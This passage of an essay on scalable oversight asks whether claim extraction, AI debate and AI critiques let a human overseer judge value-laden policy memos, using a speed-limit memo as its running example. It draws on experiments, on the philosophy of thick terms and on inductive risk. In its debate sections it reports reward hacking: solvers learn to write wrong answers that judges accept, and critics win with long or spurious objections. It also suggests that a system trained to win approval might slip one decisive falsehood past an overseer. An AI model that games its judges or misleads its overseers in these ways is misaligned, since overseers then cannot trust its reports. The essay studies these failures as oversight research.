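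Advice is among the material left out. *VERISCORE* (2024), an earlier system, also ignores advice and subjective opinions. This is reasonable for a fact-checker, but a memo with a terrible recommendation can still get a perfect score for accuracy. An overseer who sees only a list of confirmed claims might easily read it as an endorsement of the memo. Two older systems that Metropolitansky and Larson compared had the opposite fault. They had no instructions for sentences without factual claims, and they extracted "claims" from more than 90% of them.

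If the system kept a record of everything it removed, the overseer could use it as a rough first draft of the evaluative remainder, including "should" and "modest". She would have to sort through it, because it would also contain ambiguous factual sentences. The trade-off between deaths and hours would be missing if the memo never mentioned it.

Splitting a text also doesn't always make checking more accurate. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, which they divided into 1,169 subclaims. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A language model scored 0.564 when it judged each rumour whole, and 0.627 when the researchers gave it the correct label for every subclaim and matched each one with its own evidence. On another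 dataset, where they supplied no labels and repeated the same evidence for every subclaim, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

Mistakes about subclaims also spread to the verdict. When the model had to label the rumours' subclaims itself, its score fell from 0.627 to 0.596 with evidence matched to each subclaim, and to 0.434 with the same evidence repeated for every subclaim. For the speed-limit memo, this means giving the checker crash studies for the claim about deaths and traffic models for the claim about hours, rather than the city's whole file for both.

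Akhter and colleagues also recommend that a checker leave a subclaim unverified when it is unsure, but their results offer little support for this. With matched evidence, labels from a more cautious model led to a score of 0.584, slightly below the 0.596 from a less cautious one. They used a fairly small language model for the verdicts, and stronger models may handle poorly matched evidence better.

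Other studies differ on whether splitting helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight fall in accuracy and attributes it to a rule that rejects a statement if any part lacks support, even an unimportant part that is hard to verify. Leaving statements whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that accepted statements with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them. Better splitting seems to help. The method in *CREDENCE* (2026) was more accurate than an older one on all five datasets, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

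The way a system splits a text can also change how much each fact counts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the same biographies received different factuality scores depending on the splitting method. Suppose the memo makes ten claims and only the number of deaths is wrong. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the memo gets 90%. If the system splits each of the nine true claims in two, the same memo gets about 95%. This score also gives the mistake about deaths no more weight than a wrong street name.

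### Critiques for human raters

An overseer may prefer to read the memo herself and have an AI system point out its flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that this helps people notice more flaws. But the overseer may also accept a mistaken criticism without checking it. *AGISF Week 4* describes a 2022 experiment in which non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot and were often highly confident in wrong answers.

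A rise in average accuracy can hide this. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work on assistance for raters, Bridgers (2024) recommended looking separately at the cases where the assistant is right and where it is wrong. Suppose raters judge 100 claims, and an assistant is right about 88 of them. Without help, the raters get 68 of those 88 right and seven of the other 12. With help, they get 84 of the 88 right and three of the 12. Their total rises from 75 to 87, but they get fewer than half as many right among the claims where the assistant is wrong. Bridgers calls this over-trust. The four claims they still miss when the assistant is right are a sign of under-trust.

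Bridgers had no results to report at the time. A later experiment by Jain and colleagues supports showing raters the evidence without the AI's labels or reasoning. An assistant for the speed-limit memo could therefore give the overseer the relevant crash studies without telling her that the estimate is wrong.

This way of measuring over-trust needs a correct answer to compare with, which is partly why Bridgers's team chose to study factual accuracy. It would work for the criticism that the memo counts the same deaths twice, but not for the criticism that it gives too little weight to drivers' time. If reading the second criticism changes the overseer's verdict, she may have noticed something she cares about, or she may have replaced her own weights with the assistant's. Asking her for a break-even number of hours before she reads any critiques would at least show whether her weights had changed.

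### Who asks, who answers and who weighs

The table shows who does each part of the work under these methods and under debate.

| Method | Who writes the subquestions | Who answers them | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The debaters | The debaters, with a person judging the disputed point | The person, if the trade-off comes up, and otherwise the debaters |
| Amplification | The overseer and her assistants | The assistants | The overseer, or an assistant she delegates to |
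| Simulated deliberation | AI assistants and simulated participants | AI assistants | The simulated participants and whoever chose the voting rule |
| Rubric grading | Experts or a model, in advance | A grader model | The rubric's authors, or the grader if it gives one overall mark |
| Claim extraction | A model working from the text | A model with search results | Nobody deliberately, though the splitting affects how much each fact counts |
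| AI critiques | An AI critic | The overseer, using the critic's evidence | The overseer, perhaps under the critic's influence |

The best choice depends partly on how many verdicts the city needs. For a single vote on the speed limit, amplification with the trade-off at the top of the tree has a clear advantage, because the council can weigh the actual numbers of deaths and hours. This method would be impractical for a developer who has to grade 20,000 practice memos. Rubric grading can handle that many, and the council could debate and publish the weights in advance. But the council would have to set the weights without knowing which trade-offs the memos would raise, so it would also need a way to revise them when a high-scoring memo recommended something most members opposed.

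## How well debate settles contested facts

A council's verdict will be no better than the facts behind it, whichever method the council chooses. The proposal's third premise is that AI systems can check the separated claims reliably. Contested claims are a hard test of this because the person judging them often starts with a strong opinion, as many residents would about speed limits. Two recent experiments tested whether debate helps people in that position.

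### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans from a pool of 650 for the first experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less of the virus than surgical masks. Experts had already checked these claims against journal articles and labelled them true or false.

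Each judge first answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In 448 sessions, the judge then followed three rounds of debate between two copies of the language model GPT-4o, and could question either one. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random. In both kinds of session, the judge then answered again.

| Share of correct answers | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
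|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues report that its advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but about half of that is because the adviser made those judges worse. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so a single adviser may help them just as much.

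Before the debates, sceptical judges were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would get a specific claim right. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help opinionated people, but not that it can overcome an opinion that is leading them to the wrong answer.

The second experiment comes closer to that. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They chose the statements so that someone with a false general belief would tend to pick the false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably reject the true statement that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market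 for them. About half the judges started with the false general belief, and each of them saw only one debate or adviser.

The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, where two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Debate therefore seems able to correct some false beliefs, though 57.6% is less than eight points above chance. The researchers wrote the statements and no outside experts verified them, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

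Judges were right more often when they were very confident after a debate. They were correct on 75% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 85, but these were only 27.6% of all answers. An overseer could accept only her most confident judgments, but she would then have to get more evidence on most claims.

### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

In both experiments the researchers told the adviser which side to argue, so it was wrong about half the time, which is a harsh test for judges who trust it. In the 140 sessions where Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges in a debate are less exposed to this problem because one of the two debaters always defends the right answer.

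An ordinary AI system gives the answer it finds most likely, and that answer is usually right. Recchia and colleagues used such a system as their comparison. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They ended up right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look into, which is no better than if they had accepted every answer.

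In a smaller experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, and the figure was 73% for those who also read a one-round debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten consulting a leading model that chooses its own answer. A gain over an adviser who is wrong half the time is therefore weak evidence that debate would improve on the AI help people already have. Debate could still be useful, because an overseer who accepts every answer has no protection against a deceptive system.

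It is also unclear how much the arguing contributes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win raised a judge's accuracy by four points. But the judge did almost as well, at close to 77%, when it heard from two advisers who took opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge did not benefit when they did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement and that later rebuttals made no difference. The mathematical results on debate rely on a critic who finds the faulty step, so these experiments may instead be measuring the simpler benefit of hearing both sides.

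### From one claim to the next

Suppose a debate convinces an overseer that a memo overstates how many deaths a lower speed limit prevented in another city. She might then judge the next claim about that city more accurately without a second debate. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges about a different subtopic from the one they had seen debated. For example, a judge who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

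These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate. There is only weak evidence that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, although the paper concludes that it does. The rise was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also notes that judges did about equally well whether or not the question matched the debate, but the interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so most of the benefit could still disappear. Until a larger study settles this, it is safer to assume that each subclaim needs its own check.

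Combining several people's answers looks more promising. When the researchers grouped judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These results come from regrouping existing answers, so they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

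### AI systems as judges

A developer who trains a system on thousands of memos would want an AI judge for most of them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to act as one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and told the debaters about this persona too. But these AI judges gave the same answer as the participants they imitated only 66.1% of the time. This mismatch would be a problem if a developer also used them to predict how those people would weigh deaths against hours.

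The later results are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates and could still get confused.

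The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model might keep a false belief only because it was following instructions, so these figures don't show how it would handle its own mistakes.

One explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested debates about computer code and logic puzzles, and found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the Claude Opus debaters to learn much from them. That doesn't explain why the much weaker Gemma did worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that a judge can also be too weak to follow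 the arguments, but they did not test this directly.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters in most of these experiments were ordinary chatbots that nobody had trained to debate. In the full proposal, developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning, which encourages the debaters to find whatever arguments persuade the judge, true or not. Winning with false arguments would be a form of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the task any better.

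Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was right, and the share of "yes" votes became the model's reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and received the share of "no" votes as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

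Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. Stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

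But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, including those where the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

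Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, with a less reassuring result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how much it could reason before answering. That difference might explain why the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate reduces the exploitation of judges, though Kenton and colleagues do not claim this. A critic trained on policy memos could likewise learn to get a sound memo rejected with a long list of trivial complaints.

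### When more claims win

Volume sways people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In the last experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

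The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. When limited to messages of about 55 words at human speed, they did no better than debaters given extra coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

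The listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an overseer usually gives her verdict on the day she reads the memo.

These conversations are a realistic test of an overseer who discusses a policy with a single AI system, but they do not test debate, because nobody argued the other side. Correcting one statistic barely changes what voters think of a candidate, but dozens of claims in 15 minutes can clearly shift opinions about a policy. Splitting a memo into subclaims should offer some protection, because an overseer who examines claims one at a time has less reason to be impressed by their number. None of these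 experiments tested that directly.

### Why the questions have known answers

Researchers can score a judge only if they already know the right answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, although they list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that need such oversight most. The COVID-19 claims had known answers because scientists had already published the relevant studies, and the debaters could cite them. But the main claim in the speed-limit memo is a forecast about one city. No article contains the answer, so the debaters might have much less solid evidence to offer.

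The group behind the supersonic aircraft study had earlier tested debate on questions with no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether to break the law or break a promise. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing debate on the value judgments that remain once the factual claims are split off, but it could not measure whether the judge was right.

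One study measured how consistently a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided the same dilemmas. The judge saw each one debated many times by different pairs of models, and on average it chose the same side about 85% of the time. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it did so 77.7% of the time. The researchers take the consistency under debate as a sign that the judge's existing views played a large part. That is plausible, but they had not asked the judge for its views beforehand, and some of the dilemmas had one side that was much easier to defend, which could also explain the consistency.

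If the judge were deciding how many hours of drivers' time are worth one life, it would be hard to tell whether this consistency meant that skilled debaters couldn't talk her out of her values or that she ignored good arguments. Two other findings are easier to interpret. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. The debaters also often abandoned the side they had preferred when the researchers described a judge who would disagree with it. A judge who relied on such debates to form her values could end up with better arguments for the prejudices she already had.

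No published study seems to have scored the verdicts people reach on value-laden questions by combining checked subclaims. The experiments so far either score single factual claims or use value questions without scoring the answers. A combined test should be possible. Ana could say in advance that she would accept up to 150,000 lost hours for each death prevented. Researchers could then give her a memo about a past policy whose effects they know, let AI systems debate the facts, and compare her verdict with the one that follows from the true figures and her stated weight. This would show whether her verdict was right by her own standards, which is a reasonable measure when people's standards differ.

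### Five claims at 70%

Until somebody runs that test, arithmetic gives a rough idea of how errors in subclaims would affect a verdict. Suppose the verdict on the memo needs the overseer to be right about five things: the deaths prevented, the injuries prevented, the hours lost, how many drivers will obey the limit, and how much traffic will move to side streets. If she is right about each one 70% of the time, as people were after the COVID-19 debates, and her errors are independent, the chance that she is right about all five is

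0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. To be right about all five 90% of the time, she would need to be right about each one 98% of the time.

This may be too pessimistic for an ordinary memo, because Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose claims that are hard to judge. A wrong subclaim also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. For example, Ana would support the limit whether it prevented three deaths or four. Some conclusions hold as long as most of their evidence does. If five studies address the same question, an overseer who judges each one correctly 70% of the time and goes with the majority will be right overall about 84% of the time.

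Both figures assume that errors about different claims are independent. The table shows what happens if errors cluster. In the middle row, the overseer is right about 90% of the claims in half the memos and 50% in the other half, perhaps because she misunderstands some subjects. In the last row, she is right about either every claim in a memo or none of them.

| How errors occur | Right about all five | Right about at least three |
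|---|---|---|
| Independently | 17% | 84% |
| More often in some memos than in others | 31% | 75% |
| All together | 70% | 70% |

The overseer averages 1.5 errors per memo in every row. Clustering the errors in the same memos helps if the verdict depends on judging every claim correctly, because fewer memos then contain an error. It hurts if the verdict depends on a majority of the claims, because wrong judgments can then outnumber correct ones within a memo.

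Errors can also be spread across memos in a more harmful way than chance would spread them. If a system put exactly one false claim in every five-claim memo and the overseer believed everything, she would be right about 80% of the claims, but no memo she read would be entirely true. A system trained to win approval might learn to do something like this, because it only needs to get the decisive falsehood past her.

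In practice, a single cause can produce errors in several subclaims. One such cause is a mistaken general belief, the kind of error Carro and colleagues drew on to write their statements. An overseer who thinks that drivers ignore speed limits will tend to underestimate the deaths prevented, the injuries prevented and the hours lost. Another is trust in the system. Recchia and colleagues' participants often became more confident in a wrong answer because their research found nothing against it, and an overseer who reasons that way will probably do so for every claim in the memo. Subclaims can also share a source. If the city's crash records are incomplete, the estimates of deaths and injuries may both be too low.

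Adding judges does little to correct errors that share a cause. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels of seven copies of one AI model were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, and a vote preserved the mistake if most of the copies held the same false belief. It would be more useful to look for what several subclaims have in common and check that first. For the memo, the AI systems could debate whether the crash records are complete before they debate any estimate that relies on them.

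## Subclaims that look factual but carry a value judgment

The debate experiments used statements that researchers had already marked as true or false. An overseer has only a memo, and somebody must first pick out the statements that evidence could settle. The proposal's second premise is that this is possible, and it can fail within a single short sentence. Suppose the speed-limit memo includes these three:

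- Mill Road is dangerous.
- The evidence supports the claim that a lower limit would prevent four deaths a year.
- The city has been negligent in keeping the present limit.

Nobody can decide whether any of these three subclaims is true without making a value judgment. But they are phrased as factual statements, so a claim-extraction system might list them next to the traffic counts.

### Words that describe and evaluate

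A thick term, such as "cruel", "selfish" or "courageous", both describes something and evaluates it. Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing but reveal little about what it is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced this use of "thick" in 1985. He held that the world guides how people apply thick terms, so they can apply them correctly or incorrectly, and that when a thick term applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

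"Dangerous" is a milder word than "cruel", but it also combines a factual claim with a value judgment. A road with no traffic isn't dangerous, whatever anyone feels about it, but a council that agrees Mill Road is dangerous has also partly agreed that something should be done about it.

An AI checker needs something it can look up, so a developer might replace the word with a death rate. The table gives invented figures for three roads, each two kilometres long.

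| Road | Vehicles a day | Deaths in five years | Deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Road | 10,000 | 1 | 27 |
| Harbour Road | 40,000 | 3 | 21 |
| School Lane | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Mill Road has the highest death rate per mile driven, but more people die on Harbour Road. A driver choosing a route would care about the rate, while a council that can afford cameras on only one road might care more about the total. Nobody has died on School Lane, because the traffic is so fast that parents no longer let their children walk there. Residents call it the most dangerous road in the city, and could still do so after seeing all the figures.

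Choosing a measure of how dangerous a road is means deciding whose risk matters and what counts as harm. The measure also needs a cut-off, because a road with 27 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres is dangerous only if that is more risk than people should have to accept. A death rate alone, unlike the word "dangerous", doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the road.

### Whether the two parts separate

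The developer could add a count of the walks that children no longer take. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, gives reasons to doubt that such repairs can ever be complete. His example is the word "cruel", which a historian can use just to describe a king. But a parent who calls a teacher very cruel criticises him both as a teacher and as a man. Some philosophers have tried to split the word into a description, "causes deep suffering", and a separate attitude of disapproval.

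Putnam answers that surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain in every operation but were not normally cruel. He adds that someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. The proposed description isn't neutral either, because "suffering" means more than pain and "deep" means more than a large amount. "Dangerous" has similar counterexamples. School Lane is dangerous even though no one has died there, and a safe road could have a high death rate because several drivers happened to have heart attacks on it.

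John McDowell argued more generally that no neutral description picks out exactly the cruel acts. If one did, an outsider could learn to apply the word "cruel" to new cases without understanding why anyone objects to cruelty, and McDowell thinks no outsider could do this.

A language model can probably predict quite well which roads people would call dangerous, but it has learned from the writing of people who share the concern, so it is not that outsider. When it marks "Mill Road is dangerous" as true, it is predicting how those people would judge the road, including how much risk they would accept.

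Separabilists, who think that the descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated, have a good answer to Putnam's cases. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, grant that nobody can tell which acts are cruel or courageous without making some evaluation. They argue that McDowell and Putnam have refuted only the simplest kind of analysis, in which a description settles what the word applies to and the speaker then adds approval or disapproval. That analysis fits an insult such as "Kraut", which applies to all Germans. Elstein and Hurka offer two other kinds of analysis.

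In the first, the description only limits which features can justify the evaluation. Calling a distribution of goods just means roughly that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out. The word doesn't specify the feature, so someone who favours equal shares and someone who favours rewarding merit can disagree about whether the same distribution is just. But anyone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" has misused the term.

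The second kind of analysis includes a value judgment in the description. Cruelty involves causing something bad, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons were not cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the ruined talent counts because losing it is bad. Elstein and Hurka also discuss nepotism. Suppose a parent cares 20 times as much about her own child's happiness as about a stranger's. Someone who thinks 10 times as much is appropriate will call this nepotism, and someone who accepts 30 times won't, though they agree on every fact about the parent.

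On this approach, "Mill Road is dangerous" means roughly that the road exposes people to more risk of harm than they should have to bear. AI systems can estimate the risk, and the overseer can decide what counts as harm and how much is too much. This division is workable, but the original sentence still isn't a factual subclaim. Putnam and the separabilists agree that a checker can't mark it as true on factual grounds alone, but they disagree about whether a description and a few plain questions about good and bad can completely replace the word "dangerous". Elstein and Hurka call their analyses sketches and claim only to have answered one argument against separation.

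### When a neutral rewrite works

Simon Blackburn thinks that people need to separate a word's description from its evaluation to criticise the values in it. When people call grown women "cute", he argues, they are admiring an infantile and unthreatening appearance, and a critic who objects to the admiration has to distinguish it from the appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his opponents may be able to make the same criticism, because they can accept that the word implies some general description.

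Suppose the memo includes the claim that jaywalkers accounted for a third of the deaths. The word "jaywalker" describes where a person crossed and implies that they were wrong to cross there. If a checker labels the claim "not supported", it rejects the figure but doesn't challenge that judgment. Similarly, people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant even to say that someone isn't chaste. Rewriting the memo's claim neutrally, as "a third of the people who died were crossing away from a marked crossing", would lose very little.

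"Dangerous" is harder to replace, but AI systems could help test a proposed replacement. One could look for a road that meets the proposed death rate but isn't dangerous, and another for a dangerous road that doesn't meet it. If neither finds a case the overseer accepts, that rate is probably good enough for this memo. School Lane would rule out any measure based only on deaths.

### How much evidence is enough

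The claim that the limit would prevent four deaths a year contains no thick term, but deciding whether the evidence supports it requires a value judgment. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid this judgment. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand high confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

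Suppose the evidence leaves open whether the lower limit would prevent four deaths a year or only one. A checker must label the claim that it would prevent four "supported" or "not supported", and the council will adopt the limit only if the label is "supported". The limit would again add 400,000 hours a year to drivers' journeys. Ana still counts a life as 150,000 hours, and Eva, a new council member, counts it as 300,000.

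| | Ana | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from the limit if it prevents four deaths | 200,000 hours | 800,000 hours |
| Net loss from the limit if it prevents one death | 250,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Probability needed for "supported" | 56% | 11% |

The last row comes from weighing each outcome by its probability, which gives

threshold = loss from wrongly accepting ÷ (loss from wrongly accepting + gain missed by wrongly rejecting)

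Ana's cut-off is 250,000 ÷ 450,000, or about 56%, and Eva's is 100,000 ÷ 900,000, or about 11%. If the probability of four deaths is 40%, the right label is "supported" by Eva's standards and "not supported" by Ana's, though they agree about the evidence. A developer who sets the cut-off at 50% also makes a value judgment, because 50% is right only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad.

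The same issue arises when a system passes uncertain claims to people, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did. Someone has to choose the confidence level below which a person takes over, and that choice depends on how much mistakes matter compared with people's time.

### Reporting the probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children. No single decision to accept or reject the batch can suit both the doctor and the vet, and using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thinks the scientist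 should instead report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

For the speed limit, the checker would report 40%, and Ana and Eva would each compare that figure with their own threshold. This moves the value judgment from the label to the people who should make it.

Rudner had already objected to this kind of answer. A scientist who says that the probability is 40%, he argued, is accepting the hypothesis that it is 40%, and accepting that hypothesis requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also conceded that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

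Rudner's objection is less of a problem for the checker than for a theory of science. Suppose other reasonable readings of the same studies would put the probability at 30% or 50%. All these figures are above Eva's threshold and below Ana's, so neither woman needs to know which is right. The uncertainty would matter to someone with a threshold of 45%, and the checker could warn that person by reporting the range.

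Jeffrey's solution also needs an audience that can use probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a broader version of Rudner's conclusion that depends partly on how scientists have to report their results. A checker might have to choose one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If its estimate is near the boundary between two labels, it has to consider which mistake would be worse, just as it would if there were only two labels. Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey was right, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply based on theories of rational belief.

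### Choices made before the probability

A checker that reports only probabilities still relies on data that people have collected and classified. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers once tried to keep science free of values by separating discovery from justification. Personal and cultural values might influence how scientists arrived at an idea, but only reason and evidence were supposed to justify it.

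Douglas's research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, shows where this can be difficult. According to the summary in *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013), scientists had to set a statistical significance level, agree on how to interpret the data, and choose between two models of the health effects. One model assumed that doses below some threshold do no harm, and the other extrapolated the harm in a straight line down to the smallest doses. Someone who most fears missing a real danger might prefer the straight-line model, while someone who most fears a false alarm might prefer the threshold model.

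Similar choices could affect the memo's estimate. Suppose 40 people died on the city's roads in ten years. Speed clearly contributed to 20 of the deaths, and the police reports are unclear about another ten. Suppose also that the lower limit would prevent half of all deaths involving speed. It would then prevent one death a year if the unclear cases are excluded and 1.5 if they are included. An analyst might include them because overlooking a preventable death seems worse than exaggerating the benefit. That is a value judgment, and a reader who sees only the figure of 1.5 can't tell that the analyst made it.

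Betz proposes weakening the claim until nobody can reasonably doubt it. The analyst could write that the limit would prevent 1.5 deaths a year if speed contributed to the unclear cases and one if it didn't, without asserting either assumption. This goes further than Jeffrey's solution because it doesn't always require a probability. Betz models his approach on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. As he reads it, authors who can't agree on probabilities should give a range of values, and those who can't agree on a range should try to give an order of magnitude.

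This convincingly answers the charge that scientists must hide value judgments in their results, but it is less convincing as a way to help a council. A claim that the limit would prevent between zero and six deaths a year may be beyond reasonable doubt, but Ana still wouldn't know how to vote. Betz acknowledges the worry that policymakers may ignore advice that is too nuanced, and thinks it needs more research.

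The number of conditional estimates also grows quickly with the number of choices. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024, far too many for a council to read. But an AI system could calculate them all and report only whether any combination moves the estimate past about 2.7 deaths a year, the point where Ana would change her vote. If none does, she can ignore the value judgments behind those ten choices. The system can't do this for a choice that nobody has noticed, such as an old decision to leave cyclists out of the crash records.

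When a checker has to give a simple label, it can at least show the threshold it used. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments in their work. A label such as "Supported, at a threshold of 50%" would let Ana see that the checker used a lower standard than hers.

### Negligence as a mixed question

Lawyers treat whether somebody was negligent as a mixed question of law and fact. A question of fact is about what happened, such as how fast a driver was going, and a question of law is about which rule applies. A mixed question is about whether the established facts meet the legal standard, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982). Even when everyone agrees about what a driver did, someone must still decide whether a reasonable person would have taken more care.

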